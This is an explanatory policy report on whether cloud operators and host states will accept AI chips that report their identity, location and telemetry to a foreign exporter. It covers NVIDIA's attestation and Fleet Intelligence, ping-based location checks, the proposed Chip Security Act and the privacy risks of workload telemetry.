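# Will Cloud Customers and Host States Accept AI Chips That Report to a Foreign Exporter?

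## What an AI chip can report about itself and who would read it

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, and NVIDIA is by far the largest of these companies. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, often cannot tell where a chip ends up, because it may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a data center. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

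One remedy is to collect evidence from the chips. A modern AI chip can answer a query from another continent with a signed statement of what it is, and the response time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to run its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, and the requirement is meant to let them show BIS auditors which chips they hold and where.

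Five parties have a stake in such reports. The chipmaker, here chiefly NVIDIA, designs the chip and holds the keys that make its signature credible. The operator runs the data center, and the cloud customer, a company or agency, rents computing from the operator. The exporter state, here the United States, writes the export law that still applies to the chip abroad. The host state governs the territory where the data center is located. Several countries may be involved, and a Malaysian data center with an Indonesian customer and American chips is an ordinary case.

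### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation is a signed report by which a chip proves facts about itself, such as its identity or firmware, to someone elsewhere. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.) The party or server that checks the report and decides whether to accept it is the verifier. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the procedure on NVIDIA's H100 chip, partly by intercepting the software calls that carry it out. It runs roughly like this:

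1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses in the silicon. The key is unique to that chip, nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the chip, the last link in a chain that leads back to a root certificate the company signs itself.
2. When the chip starts up, it measures its firmware. To measure, in this sense, is to compute a hash, a short string that comes out different if anyone alters the file. The chip mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to produce a second key, which it uses for signing reports.
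3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The chip replies with a report containing the nonce, 64 records of measurements, and data identifying the driver and firmware versions, all signed with the second key. The nonce stops an operator from recording a good report in March and replaying it in June.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to its own copy of the root, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with a file of approved values that NVIDIA signs and publishes. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

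NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* is the reference list of fields in an attestation result. It has entries for the hardware model, a unique device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. An optional field describes the chip's links to the switches that connect it to neighboring chips. No field shows where the chip is, how busy it is, what it is computing or who has rented it.

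The party that checks a report need not be the party that acts on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's common vocabulary for the subject, calls the party that acts on the result the "relying party". Under an export rule, BIS could be the relying party and receive only a pass or fail, without holding the underlying report. Replacing NVIDIA as verifier is harder, because step 5 depends on its servers for both the revocation check and the approved values. Intel runs its own verification service, but when a customer asks it to check an NVIDIA GPU, it forwards the evidence to NVIDIA and issues no result if NVIDIA's service is down. An operator that would prefer a neutral checker can run some of the software itself, but it still depends on an American company for the revocation check and approved values.

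The proof is also one-way, because it shows the verifier that the chip is genuine and unaltered but gives the operator no information about what the verifier will do with the result.

### The same check in the customer's hands

Cloud customers already use attestation to protect their data from the operator. On an ordinary rented machine, the operator's administrators can read and change the GPU's control registers and its memory, which holds the customer's data. Confidential computing blocks this access with hardware protections. The customer's work runs inside an encrypted virtual machine, and software in that virtual machine acts as the verifier, taking the GPU through the steps above before sending it anything. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs release their session keys only after attestation succeeds.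 The hardware then protects the customer's prompts and the model's weights and output, both in memory and on the links between processors.

The protection is strong but has gaps. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers from the operator's side, 7.94% of their reads returned values in ordinary mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. But most of the housekeeping information attached to commands still crossed shared memory unencrypted, so a hostile operator could follow the commands' status. The time that large memory transfers took also hinted at their size. The design does not promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks or to prevent an operator from turning the machine off.

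Attestation works in much the same way whether it protects a cloud customer or helps a foreign government enforce export controls. Both uses rely on the same fused key, nonce and approved values, and in both the operator is the distrusted party. A customer who welcomes attestation as protection may still object when a foreign government is the relying party, but that objection cannot be to the mechanism itself. Confidential computing alone does not settle the matter, because it keeps the customer's data from the operator but leaves the chip's identity and firmware visible to anyone authorized to request them.

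### Timing the reply

The attestation result has no field for location, so a verifier has to get it some other way. Satellite positioning works badly because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative is ping-based location verification, which limits where a chip can be by timing signals between it and trusted servers at known places, usually called landmarks. A landmark sends a challenge, the chip answers in a way that proves its identity, and the landmark times the round trip.

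No signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and the division by two accounts for the journey out and back. A reply after 3 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 450 km away. With several landmarks the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

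Real networks make the circles too big. Light in glass fiber moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a chip that answers in 3 milliseconds over fiber is within 300 km, rather than the 450 km that the light-speed bound gives. A verifier who is sure the whole path was fiber can use the smaller figure. Cables also take detours, routers hold packets in queues and often give pings low priority, and the chip takes time to respond. Each millisecond of delay adds 150 km to the light-speed bound.

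Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, show that accuracy depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. They built a tool for customers to check their own provider's claims and tested it on rented GPUs, using the fiber speed. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, 30 landmarks responded and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik. For a Blackwell B200, they used 169 measuring points, discarded one that reported a physically impossible time, and placed the machine within 44 km of its stated data center. They placed an older V100 within 270 km, using a similar number of points but none as close. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km), a figure it takes from the Center for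 Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. At best, then, the method can identify a metropolitan area, which may be enough to identify the data center if the area has only one large one.

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the landmark that contacted it, but a slow reply is almost no evidence of where it is. As Alpay and Alpay point out, an operator can add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. A chip that answers slowly might be in a forbidden country, or it might be nearby behind a congested link. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe further ways to cheat. An operator with private high-speed fiber could make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is, which would fool a verifier that reasons from typical delays but not one that assumes only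 the speed of light. Anyone who takes over a landmark can falsify the times outright. Chips in crates or warehouses cannot answer, so a diversion in transit goes unnoticed until somebody expects the chip to appear online. The check also depends on the chip's secret key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's name, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as the main security problem.

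### From the serial number to the customer's data

A verifier can learn a chip's identity, firmware and rough location from attestation and ping timing. Most of the disclosures that cloud customers fear would come instead from telemetry (measurements of a running machine, such as power draw, temperature and utilization) and the operator's business files.

Suppose a neocloud near Johor Bahru, Malaysia, rents a B200 to a bank in Jakarta that is training a model to spot fraud. The table lists everything anyone might want in a record of that chip, from least to most revealing. The chip, the bank and the values are imaginary.

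| Disclosure | Imagined entry | Where it would come from | Who would mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | B200, serial number 1234567890213 | Attestation | Hardly anyone for one chip; the operator, once someone counts the whole fleet |
| Location | Within 40 km of Johor Bahru | Attested identity plus ping timing | Host state, above all for government or military sites |
| Firmware and configuration | Driver 590.16, secure boot on, debugging off | Attestation | Operator and host state, since old versions have known flaws |
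| Utilization | 94% busy, drawing 900 watts | Telemetry | Operator, whose rivals would like to know how full it is |
| Type of workload | Training, probably a language model | Inference from telemetry, or the customer's own declaration | Cloud customer |
| Customer's name | The Jakarta bank | Contracts, billing and identity checks | Cloud customer, and the operator guarding its client list |
| Customer's data | Account histories | Access to the machine's memory or storage | Cloud customer, and any state whose law protects the data |

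The last column omits the chipmaker because it has little to lose from any single entry. It worries more that buyers will switch to other suppliers. The column also omits the exporter state because that state is requesting the reports and would object to information missing from them.

The order is a judgment and could change. Location ranks low because knowing only that a commercial data center lies within a circle 40 km across reveals little about it, but a defense ministry might rank location above everything else. A precise location would also rank higher. The verifier does not have to learn even the rough location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches a chip that works out its own position and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This is an example of privacy-preserving attestation, in which the verifier learns only whether a rule is met.

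The table's categories overlap in practice. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the Fleet Intelligence software gathers from each enrolled machine, including its serial numbers, firmware versions, public internet address, hostname, power draw, utilization, and how active the chip's circuits are for each of several number formats. The list includes no customer names or customer data, but a public internet address gives a clue to the machine's location and operator, and an operator that uses tenants' names as hostnames would send those names too. NVIDIA says it collects cumulative energy use partly for "understanding which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time". Anyone who holds both the telemetry and the rental records can link the two. One of the main disputes between customers and supporters of disclosure is how much telemetry alone reveals about a workload.

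Avellar and Grunewald divide the exporter state's task into checking where chips are, who has them, and what they are used for. Ping timing helps with the first. For the second, they propose tighter identity checks on buyers and audits of those checks. For the third, they propose comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business and auditing how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. None of these requires reading a customer's data, but the second and third do require customers' names, which better chip design cannot supply.

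The proposals differ on who would hold the record. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers set up the landmark servers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, supports the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location verification. It argues that fears of government surveillance are unfounded because companies would receive the data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may reassure an American privacy advocate, but a host state is likely to notice that the companies, the certifying agency and the authorities all answer to the US government.

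### What counts as acceptance

People who say that operators or governments "accept" reporting chips can mean three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Acceptance sometimes means stated approval. When NVIDIA launched Fleet Intelligence for general use, it quoted Chuan Li, the chief scientific officer of the cloud company Lambda, praising the service's alerts and reports. Li was describing a maintenance tool, so his praise is not evidence about whether Lambda would share the tool's output with an export agency. NVIDIA also says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but this doesn't show that operators would accept such sharing, because they enrolled at least some of those GPUs while the service was optional and useful for spotting faulty hardware.

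Acceptance can also mean signing a contract or, between states, a treaty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. An operator that signs on those terms shows that it prefers monitored chips with partner status to going without that status, but not whether it would agree to the same monitoring if it had another supplier of equal quality.

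The most demanding sense of acceptance is continued compliance, which means keeping the software installed, leaving the chips reachable, and reporting honestly after the hardware has arrived and the seller has less leverage. Signing an agreement does not guarantee this. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald recount, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to show to inspectors in place of equipment already shipped. Attestation would make that deception much harder, because a replica has no fused key to respond with. It would help less if an operator stopped responding, because the landmark server cannot distinguish between a chip that is broken, unplugged for repairs, cut off by a network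 fault, smuggled to Shenzhen, or held by an owner who no longer wants to comply.

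## The case for disclosure as a condition of sale

Supporters of reporting chips argue that smugglers are moving large numbers of chips into China, that existing checks miss much of this traffic, and that a country selling something so valuable may require buyers to show where it went. They see some use even in a chip that stops reporting. At present BIS often doesn't know which chips to ask about, and a missing report would identify one, even if BIS couldn't tell at once whether the chip was broken, unplugged or in China.

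### How much smuggling there is

The estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 comes from a model rather than a count. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum for the total. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research group, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Tavenner discussed the evidence with Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers behind CSET's study of location verification, and equates the estimate to the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

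The weak point in estimating the total is the undetected share of the trade. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is hidden. Suppose the schemes known from court records added up to 100,000 chips (an invented figure). The true total would be 200,000 if half the trade were hidden and a million, five times as many, if 90% were.

This uncertainty weakens the supporters' case only somewhat. The detected schemes show that organized diversion happens, and knowing little about its scale is itself a reason to start checking where chips are. But a duty on every foreign buyer is easier to justify as proportionate if smugglers took a million chips than if they took 100,000.

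BIS now relies on trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and end-use checks, in which the exporting country's officials visit to confirm where goods are and how the buyer is using them. Feldgoise says these methods have detected smuggling, and that stopping all of it would be impossible, so the aim is to break up the large rings. But he thinks the system is struggling with AI chips. Most of the chips that American companies sell abroad are made outside the United States, so American officers have few chances to intercept them. End-use checks also depend on what the inspector is shown, which is why the smugglers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly kept replica servers.

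No foreign company is entitled to a B200, and US export law already attaches conditions to the sale, so adding a disclosure requirement would be nothing new in principle. Sending a signed report of a chip's identity and rough location is arguably less of a burden on an operator than a visit from an American official. The argument is strongest before the sale, when the buyer can still decline, and weaker for chips that an operator bought under earlier terms and has already installed.

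### Timing signals or sending inspectors

An exporter allowed to ask for proof of location still has to choose a method. CSET compared five: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, ping timing, and "topology" methods, which infer a chip's place from the networks it connects to. CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

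The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. This is a strong result within the model because it does not depend on one favorable set of assumptions, but it describes modeled programs, and running more scenarios does not add observations of real smugglers.

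Comparing programs per dollar can also mislead, because it ignores how many chips each program finds in total. Suppose one program costs $1 million and finds 100 smuggled chips, while another costs $50 million and finds 4,000. The first finds more chips per million dollars (100 against 80), but the second finds forty times as many overall. A government that cares mostly about keeping computing power out of China might prefer the second.

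Feldgoise acknowledges that ping timing has "serious limitations". He expects it to give investigators leads when a chip turns up outside its intended location and to make smugglers spend money on evading the check, but he calls the size of the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads, and would at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

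The two methods intrude on a host state in different ways. Ping timing replaces occasional visits from foreign officials with ongoing queries to the chips. Comparing how many chips each method detects per dollar does not show which intrusion a government would prefer. That preference could still affect the comparison, because a ping system finds fewer chips per dollar if large operators refuse to take part.

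### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make disclosure a legal condition of sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, and its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. On June 28, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a version as an amendment to the House bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes, would include the Act.

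By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The Chip Security Act's place in the final law was still unsettled on November 18, when Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

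Huizenga's text would require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Commerce Secretary names. The Secretary could accept any of these:

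- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary finds reliable
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's "attestations" are statements from a company, not from a chip. They are conditional on a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary keeping continuous, secure control of the chips. The Secretary could also set different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so Commerce might accept a statement from an American cloud company in Johor but demand pings from a Malaysian competitor nearby. Differences in smuggling risk may justify this, but the competitor would have reason to see it as a commercial handicap.

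The deadlines are long. If the Act became law on December 31, 2026, Huizenga's text would produce this timetable:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins | 1 year | December 31, 2027 |
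| Commerce completes its first review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 31, 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms from that review | 2 more years | December 31, 2030 |

Rehman, who supports the bill's aim and claims no legal expertise, thinks this is far too slow. She also objects that the inspections are only "periodic". An operator who knows when the inspector is coming can move incriminating equipment, which is why nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits. This is less of a problem for a ping system, because a landmark server can query a chip at any hour without a site visit.

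The wording also softened between March and June. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's later text calls for it only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce will have sent to Congress, so a cautious Commerce report would limit the requirement.

Two provisions affect how much the US government would learn. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. Under this provision, BIS would hear nothing about chips that pass. The Secretary could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user, and demand the information needed to maintain it. The CAIS Action Fund's assurance that companies would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of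 diversion fits the first provision but not the second. The text does not define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the record would list the neocloud that owns a chip or the bank that rents it.

The bill would also do little at first for designs that reveal less. Its initial requirement relies on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so a privacy-preserving method still in the laboratory would probably have to wait for the later reviews. The Secretary is told to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks only at that later stage. The bill also specifies that it does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A more private design could therefore be adopted more easily under the rules if it works through software or firmware than if it needs a new chip.

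Huizenga's text makes some allowance for foreign resistance and for the possibility that buyers would go elsewhere. The regulations would have to explain how the duty applies in countries with data localization or privacy laws, and offer flexibility where those laws call for it. The Secretary would compare American chips with foreign ones every year, and could waive the requirements if the mechanisms put an undue burden on US competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules had reached the market in sufficient volume. A waiver would also require further national security findings and 30 days' notice to Congress.

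The industry's ability to build such mechanisms is less in doubt than it was. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, said that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could build them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an interview by MIT Technology Review, Foster had nothing in writing from the company, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA announced its own location requirement.

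### When the chip stays put and the customer is elsewhere

Location verification cannot detect remote use of a chip, however accurate its timing becomes. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one, and the chip would pass every ping test because it would be at the location listed on its export license.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*), a type of rule that can take effect without the usual round of public comment beforehand. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to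 Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

NVIDIA says it is implementing the remote-access rules worldwide, and it supports legislation that would give them explicit statutory authority. Supporters can fairly call the rules a logical extension of chip controls, since a restriction on exporting computing power does little if the people it targets can rent the same power over the internet. But the rules change what the exporter has to know, because somebody now has to identify the cloud customers. A chip buyer could accept location reporting without agreeing that its customers should be identified.

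### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory

In December 2025, NVIDIA described its new monitoring software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centers save energy and spot failing parts. Less than a year later, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the software. Bloomberg judged the wider compliance program to be a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). NVIDIA made the announcement the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

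NVIDIA has not said when the duty begins, as Voltgrid News also noted. In its statement, the company said only that it "will require" Fleet Intelligence. As worded, the requirement leaves out American neoclouds. It also seems to leave out companies, universities and ministries that run chips for themselves, although NVIDIA says it will continue its own checks at customer sites after shipment. The statement does not limit the duty to new purchases, so an operator might have to enroll machines it bought when the service was optional.

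The software consists of an agent, a small program that runs on each server, and an NVIDIA-hosted service that receives the agent's data. Besides the serial numbers, addresses and utilization figures described earlier, the agent gathers data on the host machine, the links between GPUs, and the network. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent's manual, lists a command that displays the machine's processor, memory, disks, operating system and network interfaces. According to NVIDIA, the agent reads these details without changing the machine's configuration. It also collects attestation evidence daily or on demand and sends it to NVIDIA's verification server, which returns a pass or fail.

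The operator sees the results on a dashboard that shows usage, power and memory across its whole fleet, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. NVIDIA hosts the service, so it receives the telemetry, and it plans to use anonymous fault data from all its customers to predict failures. The operator can later give BIS an inventory report, which NVIDIA signs so that any third party can confirm that the service produced it and nobody has altered it. NVIDIA recommends these signed reports for audits and regulatory compliance.

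On this description, BIS would receive a list of machines rather than a live feed of their activity, which is a point in the supporters' favor. But this limit is procedural rather than technical, because the detailed telemetry still reaches an American company, and American authorities can subpoena it. The signature protects the list from tampering but does not prove that the operator enrolled every machine it owns.

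NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that outsiders can audit it. The *fleet intelligence agent* page on pkg.go.dev lists it under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. A suspicious operator can inspect the code that gathers the data, or write sample output to a local file and look at it. This does much to address the fear of hidden collection, but it does not show who reads the data afterwards, because that happens on NVIDIA's side.

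How the tool proves location is less clear. The manual lets an operator assign each machine to a "compute zone", such as one data center, but the operator types in this optional label, so a smuggler in Shenzhen could enter "Johor". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from server telemetry and communications latency, which would make it a form of ping timing. CSET found ping timing acceptable but inventory tools insufficiently secure. Fleet Intelligence began as an inventory and maintenance tool, so whether it meets CSET's standard probably depends on how well NVIDIA has built the timing check.

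The daily attestation check has gaps too. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, it works only on Blackwell and newer chips. An operator can enroll older Hopper machines, such as those with H100s, but Fleet Intelligence will not attest them. The guide also limits attestation to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, so a machine that a customer rents in that mode is left out of the check meant to reassure the exporter. The two are not inherently incompatible, since confidential computing itself relies on attestation, but for now NVIDIA's product does not support both at once.

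Finally, the agent has an "unenroll" command that erases its credentials and stops it from sending data. NVIDIA would presumably notice if a fleet stopped reporting, but the software does not force the operator to continue. The deterrent is the prospect of losing the next shipment or, in Southeast Asia, official partner status, so the arrangement is strongest with operators that expect to keep buying from NVIDIA.

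### What buyers would get in return

Supporters also argue that verification would help foreign buyers, because if Washington could confirm where chips are, it could more safely approve sales to places it now considers risky. Huizenga's text gives this idea some support, since Commerce's reports would include any recommendations for more flexible export rules, by country, for chips that carry security mechanisms. But Commerce could recommend nothing, and the text doesn't require anyone to act on a recommendation.

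Few buyers have made this argument in public. The clearest statement comes from Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts. The Illinois company sells NVIDIA hardware and has set up an Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that if promising to adopt Fleet Intelligence helped the company's customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He also called the new export rules "another hurdle" and worried that they could end up "vilifying an entire region".

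This is thin evidence. Rudometkin works for an American seller that profits when licenses are granted, and he was speaking on the day of NVIDIA's announcement, before anyone had tested the requirement. He did not say whether Malaysian operators would willingly send their telemetry to NVIDIA, or whether the Malaysian government would mind. Still, his answer suggests that a company facing a license requirement may decide monitoring is worth accepting.

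That trade works only if disclosure leads to a license. NVIDIA presented its requirement as an anti-smuggling measure and did not say that enrolling would make approval easier. An operator that enrolls now has to disclose first and hope that BIS will count it in its favor.

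## The case of cloud customers and chipmakers against disclosure

An operator that enrolls in Fleet Intelligence shares information that partly concerns its customers, who had no part in the agreement. Public objections tend to combine several worries. Customers may fear that telemetry will show what they are computing, or that the operator's records will show who they are. Operators may fear that data on their fleets will expose their business. An attacker who got into the reporting channel could also harm anyone who depends on the chips. These worries need to be considered separately because they have different remedies. For example, hiding a chip's power draw does not stop the operator's records from identifying a customer.

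### What power and utilization reveal about a workload

Telemetry can reveal a customer's secrets even if no one reads the customer's data. Suppose it shows 1,000 chips busy with one training job for 30 days. Anyone who sees it knows that the customer has used 720,000 GPU-hours on a new model and can guess when the model will be ready. An AI company would treat both facts as trade secrets, and a hedge fund might want to hide that it was training a model at all.

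This fear depends on telemetry revealing what job a chip is running, and training does leave a recognizable trace. When a finished model answers a query (inference), the chip only runs data forward through the model. A training step adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip briefly draws less power. This cycle repeats for as long as the job lasts.

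*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be detected from nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, read once a second. The counters cover processor and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host machine. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

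The remaining errors could still matter to customers. The classifier caught 98.9% of training runs but also flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If customers ran 1,000 training jobs and 9,000 other jobs, it would flag 989 of the training jobs and about 275 of the others, so more than one in five flags would be on a job that was not training.

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the model running on an NVIDIA A40, an older data center chip, using only power and temperature readings available to an ordinary user. They took readings about seven times a second for two minutes. They identified the model's family with 95% accuracy for language models and 91% for vision models, and could also infer its number of layers. But the classifier was choosing among eight public models of each kind, and the researchers had already given it traces of all of them. There would be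 no earlier trace of an unpublished model, though a snooper might still estimate its size.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified workloads without using the chip's own counters. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

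| Study | Signal | Readings per second | What the classifier told apart | Accuracy | Does Fleet Intelligence collect the signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters | 1 | Training from other work | 98.2% | Yes, all nine |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature | About 7 | Model families | 95% (language), 91% (vision) | Yes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | 10 million | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% | No |

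The exposure comes from telemetry, since attestation and ping timing collect none of these signals. Fleet Intelligence gathers more than Rahman and Tajdari needed. NVIDIA recommends one of its figures on circuit activity for tuning "quantized inference workloads", so the company itself uses it as a clue to the kind of work. NVIDIA's list gives no sampling rate, which matters because a reading every few minutes would probably blur the rhythm of individual training steps, though it would still show how long and how hard a chip had worked.

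A scheme without the counters could also leak information if it made chips perform timed tasks. Saleh K. (2026) found in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that delays in computation and memory access reveal utilization patterns even without trusted firmware.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites earlier classifiers that were about 95% accurate in laboratory tests, but cautions that conditions in a working cloud may differ, so this accuracy may not carry over. The three newer studies also recovered no prompts, training data or model weights. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that have recovered weights and users' text, but these used signals that are not on NVIDIA's list, such as electromagnetic emissions or the internal routing of certain models. Customers' fear of exposure is therefore well founded for the type and scale of their work, plausible for the design of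 their models, and poorly supported for the data itself.

NVIDIA partly conceded the point when Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to the company. It replied that customers with security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing, should have telemetry disabled. That advice is hard to reconcile with a requirement that neoclouds run a telemetry service.

Telemetry is also poor evidence against an operator determined to cheat. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator controls the software that reads the counters, so it could invent the figures or replay old ones. Reporting telemetry would therefore take some privacy from honest customers without preventing a dishonest operator from faking compliance. This is a good argument for leaving power readings out of export reports, since they aren't needed to check where a chip is.

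### Who rents the chips

For some customers, merely being on the customer list is sensitive. A bank may not want its rivals to learn which cloud it uses, and a ministry may not want a foreign government to know that it rents AI chips at all. A copied customer list also stays useful to a rival, a thief or a prosecutor for years, long after telemetry such as power readings has lost most of its value.

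American cloud companies made a version of this case in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a "know your customer" (KYC) rule. The rule would have required US providers of rented computing to identify their foreign customers and report them to Commerce, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). Providers would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks.

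Amazon Web Services said the Commerce Department's proposed rule could push customers toward foreign clouds and less secure machines of their own, according to Friedman's *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024) reports that Microsoft asked the department to remove what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint filing by trade associations, expressed concern that reporting on large AI models would undermine trust in American providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud firms, also objected in i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

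All of these commenters sell cloud services or represent companies that do, and they were predicting customers' behavior rather than reporting it. Two other comments came from outside the industry. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the rule also threatened free speech online.

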